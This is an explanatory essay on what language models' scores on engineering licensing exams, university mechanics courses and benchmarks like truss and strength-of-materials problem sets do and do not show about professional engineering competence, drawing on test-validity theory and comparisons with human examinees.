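# What language models' scores on closed-book engineering exams do and do not show about professional expertise

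## The exams, the licence and the step from a score to competence

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes documents. Since 2023, researchers have been giving models exams written for engineering students and engineers. Some are university exams in mechanics, the study of forces, motion and the strength of solid parts. Others are practice versions of the two exams that engineers take to get a US licence. Models pass many of these exams, and in some studies they outscore engineering faculty. Does outscoring engineers on a mechanics exam mean that a model can do their job?

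A graduate with top marks in mechanics starts as a junior, and a senior engineer checks the junior's calculations for some years. Everyone involved has a rough sense of how much the marks count, based on long experience with people. Before we apply that sense to a language model, it helps to know what the exams contain, what a licensing board does with a pass, and which assumptions link a person's score to their ability to do the job.

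### What candidates sit

A single lecturer typically writes a university mechanics exam for one course. The exam usually has a handful of multi-part problems to solve in two or three hours, and a marker who reads the working can give credit for a sound method despite an arithmetic error.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), a nonprofit made up of the licensing boards of the US states and territories, writes both national licensing exams. The Fundamentals of Engineering exam (FE exam) comes first, usually around graduation. According to NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2026), the appointment lasts about six hours, and candidates have five hours and twenty minutes of that to answer 110 questions, or a little under three minutes per question.

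The FE exam comes in seven versions by discipline. For the mechanical version, NCEES's *Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) Mechanical CBT Exam Specifications* (2020) lists 9 to 14 questions on statics (bodies at rest), 10 to 15 on dynamics and vibration, and 9 to 14 on mechanics of materials (stress and bending). Together these make up between a quarter and two-fifths of the exam. The rest ranges from calculus to heat transfer, with 4 to 6 questions on ethics.

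The Principles and Practice of Engineering exam (PE exam) is narrower and gives more time per question. Candidates pick a discipline and, in the civil and mechanical versions, answer 80 questions in eight hours, or six minutes each. Some of the smaller disciplines have 85 questions. The machine design version has 17 to 26 questions on mechanics of materials, including bending, buckling and fatigue, and fewer on design requirements, risk assessment, project management, and codes and standards (NCEES, *Mechanical—Machine Design and Materials CBT Exam Specifications*, 2025). NCEES chooses the topics by surveying licensed engineers. Its chief officer of exams, Jason Gamble, told candidates that the surveys establish what someone with four years of experience "should be expected to know to protect the public".

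Most questions on both exams are multiple choice with one right option. Others have several right options, or require the candidate to click on part of a drawing, drag items into order, or type in a number. A computer marks each answer with no partial credit, so a candidate who sets up a problem correctly but drops a factor of two scores zero on it, the same as one who guessed wrong. Every paper includes a few trial questions that do not count towards the score, and candidates cannot tell which they are.

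NCEES converts the number of correct answers to a scaled score, which evens out small differences in difficulty between versions of the exam, and compares it with a minimum passing score set by subject experts. It does not publish this minimum, which shifts slightly with difficulty, and it does not require a fixed share of candidates to pass. NCEES reports that 61% of the 401 people who took the machine design PE exam for the first time in the first half of 2026 passed, as did 39% of the 140 repeat takers.

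The questions are secret too. Candidates sign a nondisclosure agreement before they start and never get their questions back. Outside researchers therefore have to test models on practice questions and choose a pass mark themselves. So "the model passed the PE exam" usually means that it reached the chosen mark on a practice exam.

NCEES makes modest claims about what a pass means, even for people. In *Using the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) Examination as an Outcomes Assessment Tool*, an NCEES white paper for university departments, Crawford, Steadman and colleagues (2026) describe the FE exam as a measure of minimum technical competence. They concede that most of its questions are not "complex" engineering problems as degree accreditors define the term. They add that a pass shows only an average minimum competence across the whole exam, not competence in every subject. A candidate who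 is weak in mechanics can make up for it in thermodynamics.

### Which books are in the room

A closed-book exam is one that candidates sit without their own books, notes or the internet. The licensing exams are closed-book in this sense, but NCEES supplies a reference handbook for every exam as a searchable PDF on the candidate's screen. For some PE exams, including civil, it also supplies the design standards that engineers in the field must follow, while the mechanical PE exams come with only the handbook. Candidates may bring one approved calculator but not a phone.

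The PE exam was open-book when it was on paper, and candidates brought whatever they liked. In *The PE Exam Behind the Curtain*, an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers, an examiner named Miller recalls rolling suitcases, hand trucks stacked with milk crates, and one person who wheeled in a bookcase. NCEES ended this discipline by discipline as it moved the exams to computers, a move it wanted partly for security. The FE exam went first, in January 2014. *Transition of Professional Exams to CBT* (Dekle, 2016), a set of slides by the NCEES manager in charge, names the references as the exam committees' main difficulty with the PE exams, because the committees already had a bank of questions but no reference books of their own to hand out. The civil exam, the largest, stayed on paper until October 2021 and moved to computers in April 2022, a year ahead of plan, because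 COVID-19 rules had cut the number of people NCEES could seat in a room. All NCEES exams are now on computer.

Dekle also notes that NCEES replaced essay answers with multiple choice between 1996 and 2002. This earlier change may matter more here, because candidates who once had to write out a solution now have to arrive at an option.

Under the closed-book rule, a human candidate has only the handbook, a calculator and memory. The rule is informative because human memory is limited. Hardly anyone can memorise several thousand worked solutions, so a person who gets most of an unfamiliar paper right has very probably learned the methods.

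The same rule takes almost nothing away from a model, because what it absorbed from its training text is in its parameters. That text probably included mechanics textbooks, lecture notes, solution manuals and forum threads in which students worked through practice papers. A closed-book score for a model means that the model had no search engine and no files to open. That is a real restriction, and in one way a harsher one than candidates face, since a model may get neither the handbook nor a calculator unless the researcher provides them. But it does not make memorising a poor strategy, as the rule does for people. This does not show that models pass by memory. A model does not keep a clean copy of everything in its training text, and experiments are needed to find out how much of a given score is recall.

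### The rest of the licence

In the United States, the states license engineers, and passing exams is one of several requirements. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook of educational measurement, reports that licensing boards across professions normally require education, supervised experience and one or more exams. In engineering, the usual order is a degree from an accredited programme, the FE exam, about four years of work, and the PE exam. Details vary because each state's board decides who may take the exams and when.

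The exam can be narrow because the degree and the four years of work cover much of what it omits. The degree includes laboratories, projects and several years of feedback from teachers. During the four years of work, a junior engineer deals with clients who change their minds, drawings that do not match the site, and senior colleagues who send calculations back. A model that passes the exam has met only one of these requirements, and its score does not show whether it could meet the others.

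A licence also brings a legal duty called responsible charge, which is the obligation to direct a piece of engineering work and answer for it. But NSPE's *NCEES Takes On Industry Exemptions, Approves Computer-Based PE Exams* (2012) reported that some states' laws let manufacturers and utilities employ unlicensed people to do engineering work. Many capable mechanical engineers have therefore never sat the PE exam, so an engineer's competence cannot be defined as holding a licence.

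Britain relies far less on exams. The Engineering Council keeps the register of Chartered Engineers and authorises professional institutions, such as the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, to assess applicants. An applicant typically presents an accredited degree and a documented record of work, then is interviewed about that work by experienced engineers. There is no national multiple-choice exam, and the usual route has no written paper on which a language model could be tested, although the Institution of Structural Engineers sets a long design paper of its own. Registration is voluntary for most kinds of work, and it governs the title more than the right to practise.

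### Kane's chain and one beam

Testing specialists use "validity" to mean how well evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a test score. An exam is therefore not valid or invalid in itself, because the same score can be good evidence that a student learned the course but poor evidence that the student can design a crane.

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this idea into a method, which he set out at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He later applied it to licensing exams with Brian Clauser and Joanne Kane, in a chapter of Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's *Testing in the Professions* (2017). Anyone who draws a conclusion from a score relies on a chain of inferences, usually without spelling them out. Kane advises writing the inferences down and looking for the weakest, because the conclusion fails if evidence refutes any one of them,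 however strong the others are.

Each link has the form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave to everyday arguments. A general rule connects a fact to a claim, and the rule needs support and has exceptions. The chapter's example of an exception is a candidate with a disability who takes the exam under altered conditions. The examiners then need fresh evidence that the altered exam measures the same thing. A language model is a far more unusual candidate, and nobody had one in mind when gathering the support for these rules.

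An invented question that would fit either licensing exam illustrates the links. A solid rectangular steel beam, 60 mm wide and 200 mm deep, is supported at each end. It spans 4 m and carries a 20 kN load at the middle. What is the greatest bending stress: 25, 50, 100 or 200 MPa?

The largest bending moment is at midspan, and for a central load P on a span L it equals PL/4, here 20 kN·m. The section's second moment of area, which measures how well its shape resists bending, is bh³/12, or 40 million mm⁴. Stress is the moment times the distance from the beam's mid-depth to its surface (100 mm), divided by the second moment of area. The result is 50 MPa. The wrong options all come from common mistakes. A candidate who uses the formula for a load spread along the beam gets 25 MPa, one who forgets to halve the depth gets 100 MPa, and one who treats the beam as fixed at one end and free at the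 other gets 200 MPa.

The first link, scoring, goes from the answer "50 MPa" to a mark. It holds only if the key is right and the candidate worked under the stated conditions and, as Margolis and colleagues put it in their account of Kane's scheme, without prior knowledge of the specific content. A person who guesses has one chance in four of being right, but that luck mostly averages out over 110 questions. The condition about prior knowledge is harder for a model to meet. The beam with a central load must be among the most reprinted problems in engineering. If the question or a near copy was in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the mark may not reflect a calculation.

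The next step, generalisation, goes from the marks on these questions to the marks the candidate would get on all the questions that the syllabus allows. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes this range of possible exam tasks from the wider world beyond it. Part of this inference is statistical. If a candidate would get 80% of all possible mechanics-of-materials questions right, and the paper has ten of them, drawn at random, the standard error of the candidate's score on those ten is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. For the same success rate over all 110 questions, it is about 4 points. The score on the whole paper is therefore fairly steady, but ten questions are too few for a reliable claim about mechanics alone.

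The other part of this link is the assumption that success does not depend on the surface details of a question. A person who understood a question about a beam will usually cope if one support is moved a metre inwards or the load is spread along the beam. That is a fact about how people learn mechanics. It might be equally true of a given model, and researchers can check by altering known questions and seeing whether accuracy holds.

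Extrapolation is the step from exam questions to the job. The same beam in a factory shows how large that step is. A maintenance manager emails to ask whether the crew can hang a hoist from the beam over the pump room on Saturday to lift out a two-tonne motor.

Two tonnes weigh about 20 kN, so the request includes the exam question, but the email contains no span, section or diagram. Someone has to find the drawings or measure the beam, and notice any rust. The beam's own weight, which the exam question left out, would add about 9% to the stress. The hoist also has weight, and a jerk at the start of the lift increases the load. The motor may not be under midspan. The beam may well be strong enough, since the stress is 50 MPa and ordinary structural steel yields at around 250, but the bolts at its ends may be the weak point. There will be a standard for lifting equipment, and the engineer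 has to know that it exists and which edition applies. The right reply may even be that the crew should hire a mobile crane.

Extrapolating from the beam question to the hoist request assumes that the job needs the knowledge on the exam and that whatever else the job needs accompanies that knowledge. NCEES has decent grounds for the first assumption, since it builds its exams on surveys of practising engineers, and no one should approve that lift without being able to do the bending calculation. NCEES does not claim the second. Kane and his co-authors say in Davis-Becker and Buckendahl's volume that mastery of the tested knowledge is necessary for good practice but not sufficient, and that exam problems, however realistic, are not real ones.

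So a licensing exam is designed mainly to catch candidates who lack competence. A candidate who fails lacks something the job requires, and the board refuses the licence. A candidate who passes has shown no such gap, and the board grants the licence if the degree and the experience are also in order. Kane calls this final link in the chain, from competence to an action, the decision. People who infer from a model's pass that it can do engineering work are using the exam to establish competence, which is not what it was mainly designed to do.

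Even for people, the extrapolation link is the hardest to support with evidence. As Margolis and colleagues explain, the best evidence would show that those who pass do well in practice and those who fail do badly, but a licensing system makes this impossible because it doesn't let people who fail practise. Engineering is a small exception, since its industry exemptions let some people work without a licence. With models, a researcher can make the comparison by giving the same real assignment to one that fails the exam and one that passes it.

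For this comparison, job-level competence means the ability to carry real assignments through to work that a responsible engineer would accept. Answering the hoist request takes most of the steps involved. The engineer frames the problem by turning "is that all right?" into a list of ways the lift could go wrong, and finds the site's drawings and the applicable standard. Where information is missing, the engineer chooses assumptions and writes them down so that someone else can object. The engineer then checks the work, preferably by a second method, and coordinates with the people whose plans the answer affects, such as the crew, the plant manager and whoever owns the pipework underneath. Finally, an engineer signs the work where the law or the employer requires it.

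The PE exam touches on several of these, with questions on risk assessment, verification and codes. But a candidate can answer a question about verification correctly without ever having caught an error in a real calculation. An engineer can give a model any of the tasks that come before signing and judge the results. Signing makes a particular person answerable if the beam collapses, and no exam score confers that responsibility on a model or a graduate.

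## Scores that models have reached on engineering exams, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, several research groups gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest public model, practice questions for the US engineering licensing exams. The public version could not yet read images, which are common in engineering questions, so each group had to decide how to handle the diagrams of beams and pipe networks that a human candidate would see on the screen.

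### GPT-4 and the licensing papers

Frenkel and Emara (2023), in *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering*, started with 100 practice questions for the mechanical FE exam and kept the 47 they could express in text alone. GPT-4 got 76% of these right, and GPT-3.5, the free model at the time, got 51%. None of the 47 questions covered statics, which makes up about a tenth of the real exam. If GPT-4 had guessed among four options on each of the 53 dropped questions, it would have gotten about 49 of the 100 right. Frenkel and Emara thought neither model was likely to pass the FE exam while it could read only text.

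In *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)*, Naser, Ross and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on NCEES practice exams, describing some of the figures in words. They used 79 questions for the civil FE exam but only 39 for the structural PE exam, about half the length of a real one, because so many PE questions come with intricate drawings. They marked each answer right or wrong against NCEES's solutions. GPT-4 scored 70.9% on the FE questions and Bard 39.2%. On the PE questions, GPT-4 scored 46.2% and Bard 41%, a difference of two correct answers.

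GPT-4 lost some of these points because the marking was all-or-nothing. On one question in the style of the PE exam, it had to find the greatest bending stress in a beam 4 inches wide and 12 inches deep. It used a sound method but left out the division by 12 in bh³/12, so it got 156 psi instead of 1,875 psi. A university marker would have given most of the marks for that answer. Naser and colleagues counted six near misses among GPT-4's 23 wrong FE answers.

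Multiple choice can be forgiving too. In an FE solution that they print as a sample, the area under a curve comes to 7,866 when it should be 7,886, and a candidate who picked the nearest option would probably still get the mark. (The researchers changed some values to disguise the real questions, so the slip may be theirs.)

GPT-4 got every ethics question right and every structural design question wrong, which its overall score of 70.9% does not show. The structural design result would matter a lot to anyone considering using the model for work on a building.

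*Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam* (Pursnani, Sermet and Demir, 2023) reports GPT-4's scores on 134 environmental FE questions. University of Iowa staff had compiled the questions for their own students, mostly from exam preparation books, and only two had a diagram with information that the text lacked. GPT-4 got 66.4% on the questions as written. The researchers then added an instruction before each question to explain the answer and, where there were options, to give the most suitable one. With the questions themselves unchanged, the score rose to 75.4%, or 12 more correct answers.

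Some of that gain is exam technique, since without the instruction GPT-4 sometimes gave an answer that was not among the options. Some of it may also be chance. Pursnani and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the same questions at five settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. As the temperature rose, the scores were 56%, 53%, 47%, 59% and 56%. That twelve-point range is larger than the nine-point gain, even though changing the temperature adds no engineering knowledge.

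GPT-4's lowest FE score is also its most recent. Genç (2025), in *Is conversational ai ready for engineering licensure?*, gave 100 civil FE questions to ChatGPT-4, which got 49% right. It got 100% on ethics and 14% on statics, which is worse than guessing among four options. The 14% probably rests on very few questions, since one right answer in seven would produce it. It also conflicts with the earlier result on the same exam, where Naser and colleagues' GPT-4 got at least half of the statics questions right. Different questions, a different treatment of figures or a different version of ChatGPT could each explain the gap.

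Genç then tried several ways of prompting the model on the 51 questions it had missed. The best was to show it one worked example first, after which it got 30 of them right. Adding those to the first 49 gives 79, but the score could not have fallen, because Genç did not retest the 49 questions the model had already answered correctly. Guessing among four options would alone get about 13 of the 51 right.

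The FE and PE scores above are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, even in papers from 2025. The evidence on newer models comes from university courses, other countries' exams and sets of mechanics problems.

### A statics exam and a whole course

University exams give credit for working, and researchers can often get the students' results to set beside a model's.

One group gave ChatGPT-4o and o1-preview, an early model built to reason at length before answering, a series of statics tasks that ended with a first-year exam. In *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability*, Culleton and Chang (2026) summarise the group's finding that ChatGPT averaged 82% on the exam with tuned prompts, compared with 75% for the class. The prompts included explicit guidance on how to reason, which an exam paper doesn't normally supply. ChatGPT still mixed up tension and compression in trusses, which are frames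 of straight bars joined at their ends. The mistake is serious because bars can buckle under compression but not under tension. Its accuracy fell to about 50% in some cases where questions relied on diagrams.

*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) tested ChatGPT on all the assessed work in a third-year University of Illinois course on control systems, the theory of how to keep a machine such as an aircraft steady. In autumn 2024 the course had about 115 pieces of assessed work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final exam. The researchers pasted the questions into the free version of ChatGPT, the way a student would if they wanted a decent grade for almost no work.

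ChatGPT did best when the researchers gave it the relevant lecture notes first. It then earned 82.2% for the whole course, compared with a class average of 85.0%, and both scores are a B. It beat the class average on the exams, 89.7% to 84.8%, but fell below it on the projects, 64.3% to 81.0%.

The students' average exam and project scores were less than four points apart. ChatGPT scored a little above the middle of the class on the exams, but its project score was 25 points lower than its exam score. Exam results were therefore a fair guide to students' project work but not to ChatGPT's. The projects required code that controlled a system, an analysis of how the system behaved, and a technical report. ChatGPT's code did the basic job but often failed when parts had to work together or something went wrong. Its reports described methods well but justified design choices poorly and included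 precise-looking figures with no support.

ChatGPT had the lecture notes and some follow-up prompts when it scored 89.7%, so that is not a closed-book score. This help made only a modest difference. With one screenshot per question and one attempt, ChatGPT still got 85.3% on the midterms and 83.0% on the written part of the final. The final was fairly predictable, because its automatically marked part repeated homework problems with new numbers and its written part was mostly lightly changed midterm problems. That helps anyone who revised, though ChatGPT hardly improved when the researchers gave it the midterm solutions.

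In 2026 Chen, Eggl and colleagues, a team that included one of the same researchers, published a follow-up, the work-in-progress paper *WIP*. They gave six models 24 assignments, and the models' averages ranged from 93.1% to 98.5%. The choice of assignments must account for much of the difference from the 82.2% from 2024, because the model that averaged 93.1% was GPT-4o, which also dates from 2024. The assignments came from courses in introductory programming, numerical methods and algorithms, and included no exams and nothing like the three control projects. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of whether newer models have closed the gap on project work. The models did worst on short written explanations of numerical concepts, where they scored from 86.9% to 96.7%. Teaching assistants marked these explanations without knowing that a model had written them.

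### Stricter marking and questions with figures

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on *SoM-1K*, a set of 1,065 problems in strength of materials (also called mechanics of materials) that they took from textbooks and mechanics competitions. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus, solved 56.6%. GPT-3.5 solved 1.0%, compared with 51% on Frenkel and Emara's questions.

The exams differ in marking as well as topics. SoM-1K is not multiple choice, and some problems ask for a diagram of the forces inside a beam. A team of lecturers, teaching assistants and a doctoral candidate marked the responses, giving credit only if the reasoning was valid and the final answer was correct. A lucky guess can earn a mark on the FE exam, and sound reasoning with a wrong number can earn partial credit at a university. Neither earns credit on SoM-1K, so 56.6% there may well reflect more knowledge of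 mechanics than 70% on an FE practice paper.

However, all of the top scores came from giving the models written descriptions of the diagrams, which the researchers had drafted with a model and corrected by hand. Wan and colleagues also examined 100 problems that every model had failed. When Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, worked from the picture, it misread the given information in 34% of them. When it worked from the description instead, that fell to 6%. An engineer has to read a drawing without such a description, and the 56.6% score does not measure this skill. The researchers also did not test two of the strongest models of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

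*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested models on 433 four-option questions in electrical and computer engineering from Iran's 2024 and 2025 national doctoral entrance exams, using the official answer keys. The tests took place in October 2025, and the paper came out in November 2026. GPT-5 scored 79.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4%. xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 71% and 72%.

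Nearly all of the gap between the models came from questions with figures. All four models scored between 82% and 84% on questions without figures. On the 171 questions with a circuit, waveform or other figure, GPT-5 scored 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 scored particularly low on electrical engineering because more of the electrical questions had figures.

These are past papers that real candidates sat, which makes them better than practice material. But the researchers did not turn off web search in the service they used, and the answer keys were public, so they treat their scores as upper limits on what the models could do closed-book. They also put every question to every model in both Persian and English. Each model's total was nearly the same in both languages, but each got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the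 other. So a model that scores 80% can't be relied on to know a fixed 80% of the syllabus.

Culleton and Chang ran a small experiment that separates reading a figure from knowing the mechanics. They had ChatGPT-5 write statics questions in plain text and kept 25. It answered all 25 correctly, but only 17 when the same questions were redrawn as simple diagrams. Of the ten questions that needed several steps, it answered all ten correctly as text and four as diagrams, so neither the statics nor the number of steps can fully explain the drop. Culleton and Chang think the model could read the drawings well enough but did not consistently carry what it had read from one step to the next. With 25 questions, that is only a reasonable guess.

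A year after the Iranian test, figures lowered the best models' scores much less. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models 200 truss problems in October 2026, each with a figure and no answer options. A problem counted as solved only if every number was within about 1% of the correct value and every label of tension or compression was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0%, and five other models solved more than 90%.

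Apostolakis and colleagues cite Genç's 14% to show where models started. The comparison is rough, since trusses are only one part of statics and the 14% was itself uncertain. But a truss problem combines a drawing, a chain of calculations and the choice between tension and compression, all of which gave earlier models trouble. Six models now solve such problems more than 90% of the time.

### What still costs marks

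Models have improved most clearly at calculation. In 2023, Pursnani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often chose the right formula but miscalculated, and that it could reach the correct answer when asked to write a short program. In the truss test, a single error fails the whole problem, and GPT-6 Astra failed six problems out of 200.

Models have also improved on problems with figures, but more narrowly. The truss drawings are clear and all two-dimensional. Culleton and Chang left three-dimensional problems out of their experiment because ChatGPT could not solve even the ones it had written itself once they had drawn them. Many real parts are hard to describe in two dimensions, so the lack of three-dimensional problems is a significant gap in the evidence.

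Scores also still depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64.5% of the truss problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5%, although OpenAI released both in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer than the older Claude Opus 5, but the two ran at different effort settings. In one of the odder failures, only seven of the thirteen models named all the bars in a truss that carry no force, which students learn to spot by looking at the joints.

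Of these studies, only the one on the control course provides much evidence about long, open-ended work, and the version of ChatGPT it tested is two years old. Its project score therefore does not establish a limit on what current models can do.

### What the papers leave out

A high score in one of these studies shows command of the exam's syllabus, as measured by that study's marking scheme. Given a complete, well-posed truss problem with a clear drawing, GPT-6 Astra will very probably return the right forces. This is useful, and many graduates are less reliable at it. The evidence for this ability is much better than it was for GPT-4 in 2023, because the test now includes the figures and requires actual answers.

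The licensing scores are harder to interpret. Leaving out questions with figures changes what the exam covers and usually raises the model's score, as with the statics questions missing from Frenkel and Emara's test. Working without the reference handbook lowers it. GPT-4's response to one of Naser and colleagues' questions was that it could not answer without the values in a chart, whereas human candidates have plenty of reference material. Nobody has measured how far these two effects cancel out.

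Practice papers are a decent substitute for real exams. NCEES says its own contain past exam questions and match the real exam in style and difficulty. Other sets resemble it less. The Iowa set, for example, had no questions that require clicking on part of a drawing, and its mix of topics differed from the exam's. Practice questions also circulate for years, so they may end up in training data.

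The pass mark for the FE exam is not published. Naser and colleagues relied on a long-standing belief that it lies between 60% and 70%, and concluded that GPT-4 could potentially pass. With 79 questions, the standard error on GPT-4's score of 70.9% is about five points, so the result is close to the pass mark even if the belief is right. In Pursnani and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored inside that range before they added their instruction and above it afterwards. They called the higher score a reasonable pass, but also wrote that without a published mark they could not say for certain whether ChatGPT would pass or fail.

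## Comparing models with engineers and students on the same paper

One way to interpret a model's exam score is to give people the same exam. Several research groups have done this, and in one study GPT-4 outscored engineering faculty in mechanics.

Tian, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Mechanical Engineering Education*, compared three models with 46 people. They had experts write 126 new multiple-choice questions because the questions on popular exams are probably in the models' training data. The exam had 24 questions on statics and dynamics, 25 on mechanics of materials, 20 on vibration, 16 on fluid mechanics, 19 on the theory of elasticity (how solids deform under load and spring back) and 22 on continuum mechanics (the general mathematics of deforming solids and flowing fluids). Most questions asked for definitions and facts, but many needed a calculation.

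The human test-takers were volunteers from Tongji University in Shanghai and the University of Georgia: 17 undergraduates from other engineering fields, 14 mechanical engineering undergraduates, 9 graduate students in mechanics and 6 engineering faculty. Each took the exam once, closed-book, with a basic calculator and no time limit. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered every question 90 times, under six combinations of prompts and with the options in shuffled order, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered nine times.

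GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both beat the faculty average, and GPT-3.5 beat the graduate students. The faculty kept a clear lead in continuum mechanics, which Tian and colleagues attribute to its heavy use of symbols and tensors (arrays of numbers that describe a quantity such as stress in every direction at once). They plot the group averages in a chart but state only one in the text: undergraduates from other fields scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would earn.

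All three models are now old. In the 2026 truss test by Apostolakis and colleagues, the leading models were also nearly perfect at checking students' work and at standing by correct work when a student doubted it. So a model beating a professor at textbook mechanics would no longer be surprising. The meaning of such a result is much less clear, and the design of the 2024 study shows most of the ways such a result can mislead.

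### The stray medical physicist

Tian and colleagues caution that exams like theirs mostly reflect textbook knowledge, so the scores may not show how GPT-4 really compares with an expert in mechanics. They add that the score, taken at face value, could imply that GPT-4 is competent to work as a "medical physicist", which they consider highly unlikely. The example is odd, because no medical physicist took their exam and none of the questions were about medicine.

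The argument comes from *Evaluating large language models on a highly-specialized topic, radiation oncology physics* (Holmes, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That paper shares two authors with the one by Tian and colleagues, who cite its preprint. Their paragraph follows the original almost word for word, replacing radiation oncology with mechanics nearly everywhere except in the job title.

The argument makes sense in its original setting. Medical physicists make sure that radiotherapy delivers the right dose to the right place. One of them wrote a 100-question exam modelled on the syllabus for board certification, and four board-certified physicists, three residents and two research fellows took it. GPT-4 beat their average, although they did better on the 17 questions that needed a calculation. Holmes and colleagues reasoned that if the exam measured deep knowledge, GPT-4 might be able to do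 a medical physicist's job. They thought this "highly improbable", so they concluded that the exam must test fairly superficial knowledge and that the profession may need to rethink how it certifies people.

This conclusion is premature. As with the licensing exams, the knowledge tested can be deep and still be only part of the job. Holmes and colleagues also did not test whether GPT-4 could do a medical physicist's work. They judged that it couldn't, which was sensible in 2023. But the same judgement would sound about as reasonable for any later model, however capable, so the way to find out whether it is true is to give the model some of the work.

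### How much six people can show

The faculty average in the mechanics study comes from six people. The usual 95% confidence interval for a group's average is the average plus or minus t × s/√n, where n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of their scores (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average). The factor t is larger for smaller groups because they also give poorer estimates of s. For six people, t is 2.57 and √6 is 2.45, so the interval extends about 1.05 standard deviations on either side of the average.

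Suppose six faculty members averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average for all faculty like them could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 76%. A model that scored 72% would have beaten the average of these six, but we couldn't be confident that it would beat the average of another six.

Even that is generous, because the formula assumes that the researchers drew the six at random from the faculty they are meant to represent. The six were volunteers at two universities where the researchers themselves worked. GPT-4's 90 answers per question make the estimate of its score on these 126 questions very precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the human scores.

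*Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models on Course-Embedded Mining Engineering Multiple-Choice Questions* (Arranz, 2026) compared eight models with 100 undergraduates on 100 questions from an introductory course at the University of the Philippines Diliman. The questions ranged from prospecting to mining law, and the university had never published them. The students averaged 68.5, with scores from 29 to 95. GPT-5 averaged 79.0 over three attempts, at the 84th percentile of the students. Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within two points of GPT-5, while Gemini 1.0, from 2023, scored 50.7, at the 5th percentile.

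GPT-5 scored 10.5 points above the students' average, at the 84th percentile. If the students' scores were roughly bell-shaped, that percentile is one standard deviation above the average, so the standard deviation was about 10.5 points. With 100 students, the 95% confidence interval on their average is about 2 points either side, and GPT-5's lead is far outside it. The interval would have been 11 points either side if there had been only six students, and the same lead would have been weak evidence that GPT-5 outscores the average student.

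Percentiles can also make a difference in marks look larger than it is. GPT-4 was at the 43rd percentile and GPT-5 at the 84th, a difference of 12 questions out of 100. Many students scored in that range, so a few more correct answers raised a model's percentile a lot.

Arranz also separated questions that needed recall and understanding from those that needed application and analysis. Seven of the eight models showed no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. This is some evidence against the idea that models do well only by reciting definitions, although a test on 100 questions could easily miss a modest difference.

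But the course was introductory, and some of the students were geologists taking it as an elective. GPT-5 scored higher than most of the students, though at least one beat it by 16 points. The study included no working mining engineers, and Arranz warns against extending the results to practical judgement or general competence in mining engineering.

### What an average does to specialists

Engineering faculty specialise, so someone who has spent twenty years on vibration may not have opened a book on fluids since graduate school. Tian and colleagues describe their faculty as people with expertise in one or a few areas, and note that a closed-book score might not reflect all of that expertise.

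In an invented example, three engineers with different specialties sit an exam that covers their three subjects equally. Each scores 95% in their own subject and 50% in the other two, so their individual overall scores and the group average are all 65%. A model that scores 75% in every subject beats each engineer and the average by 10 points, but in each subject, the specialist outscores the model by 20 points. If the engineers work together and give each question to the specialist in its subject, they score 95%.

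The same arithmetic makes the faculty's lead in continuum mechanics hard to interpret. If five of the six faculty scored 50% on those 22 questions and the sixth, a specialist, scored 95%, that one person would raise the average by 7.5 points, to 57.5%. The lead might therefore reflect a real weakness in GPT-4, or it might be partly due to who happened to volunteer.

Holmes and colleagues approximated the effect of working together by taking the most common answer among the nine physicists for each question, breaking ties at random. This raised the physicists' score 23 percentage points above their individual average and put them well ahead of GPT-4. Doing the same with GPT-4's five attempts raised its score by only one point. GPT-4 had answered 67 of the questions correctly every time and 14 incorrectly every time, so combining its attempts could change little. The physicists tended to get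 different questions wrong, so the others could outvote one physicist's mistake.

Voting is a crude way to use specialists because two people who don't know the subject can outvote the one who does. If the three invented engineers vote, with ties broken at random and independent errors spread evenly over three wrong options, their score rises from 65% to about 78%. They score 95% by asking whichever of them knows the subject, as real engineering offices mostly do. So even the vote probably understates what a team of physicists could score on that exam if its members could talk.

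Newer models have since beaten the physicists' majority vote as well. Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, gave the same exam to five models from 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 94%, up from about 76% for GPT-4. The exam had been public since 2023, and the researchers shuffled the answer options because they could not tell whether the models had trained on it. Shuffling would stop a model from relying on a memorised answer letter, but not from recognising the right answer.

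Almost every question that gave all five models trouble concerned clinical practice, such as the guidance that a professional association issues to physicists, and only one of these questions needed a calculation. In 2023, the physicists' advantage over GPT-4 was in calculation. Wang and colleagues caution that even expert-level scores do not translate directly into an ability to plan and deliver treatment, where the information is messier and the physicist has to work with other staff.

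### Books, stakes and prompts

The people in these studies also worked under conditions that they would not normally accept. An engineer who needs the formula for the deflection of a plate would normally look it up. The volunteers in the mechanics study had no books, not even the kind of handbook that licensing candidates get, and this rule lowers a person's score far more than a model's. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of what they could do in ordinary work.

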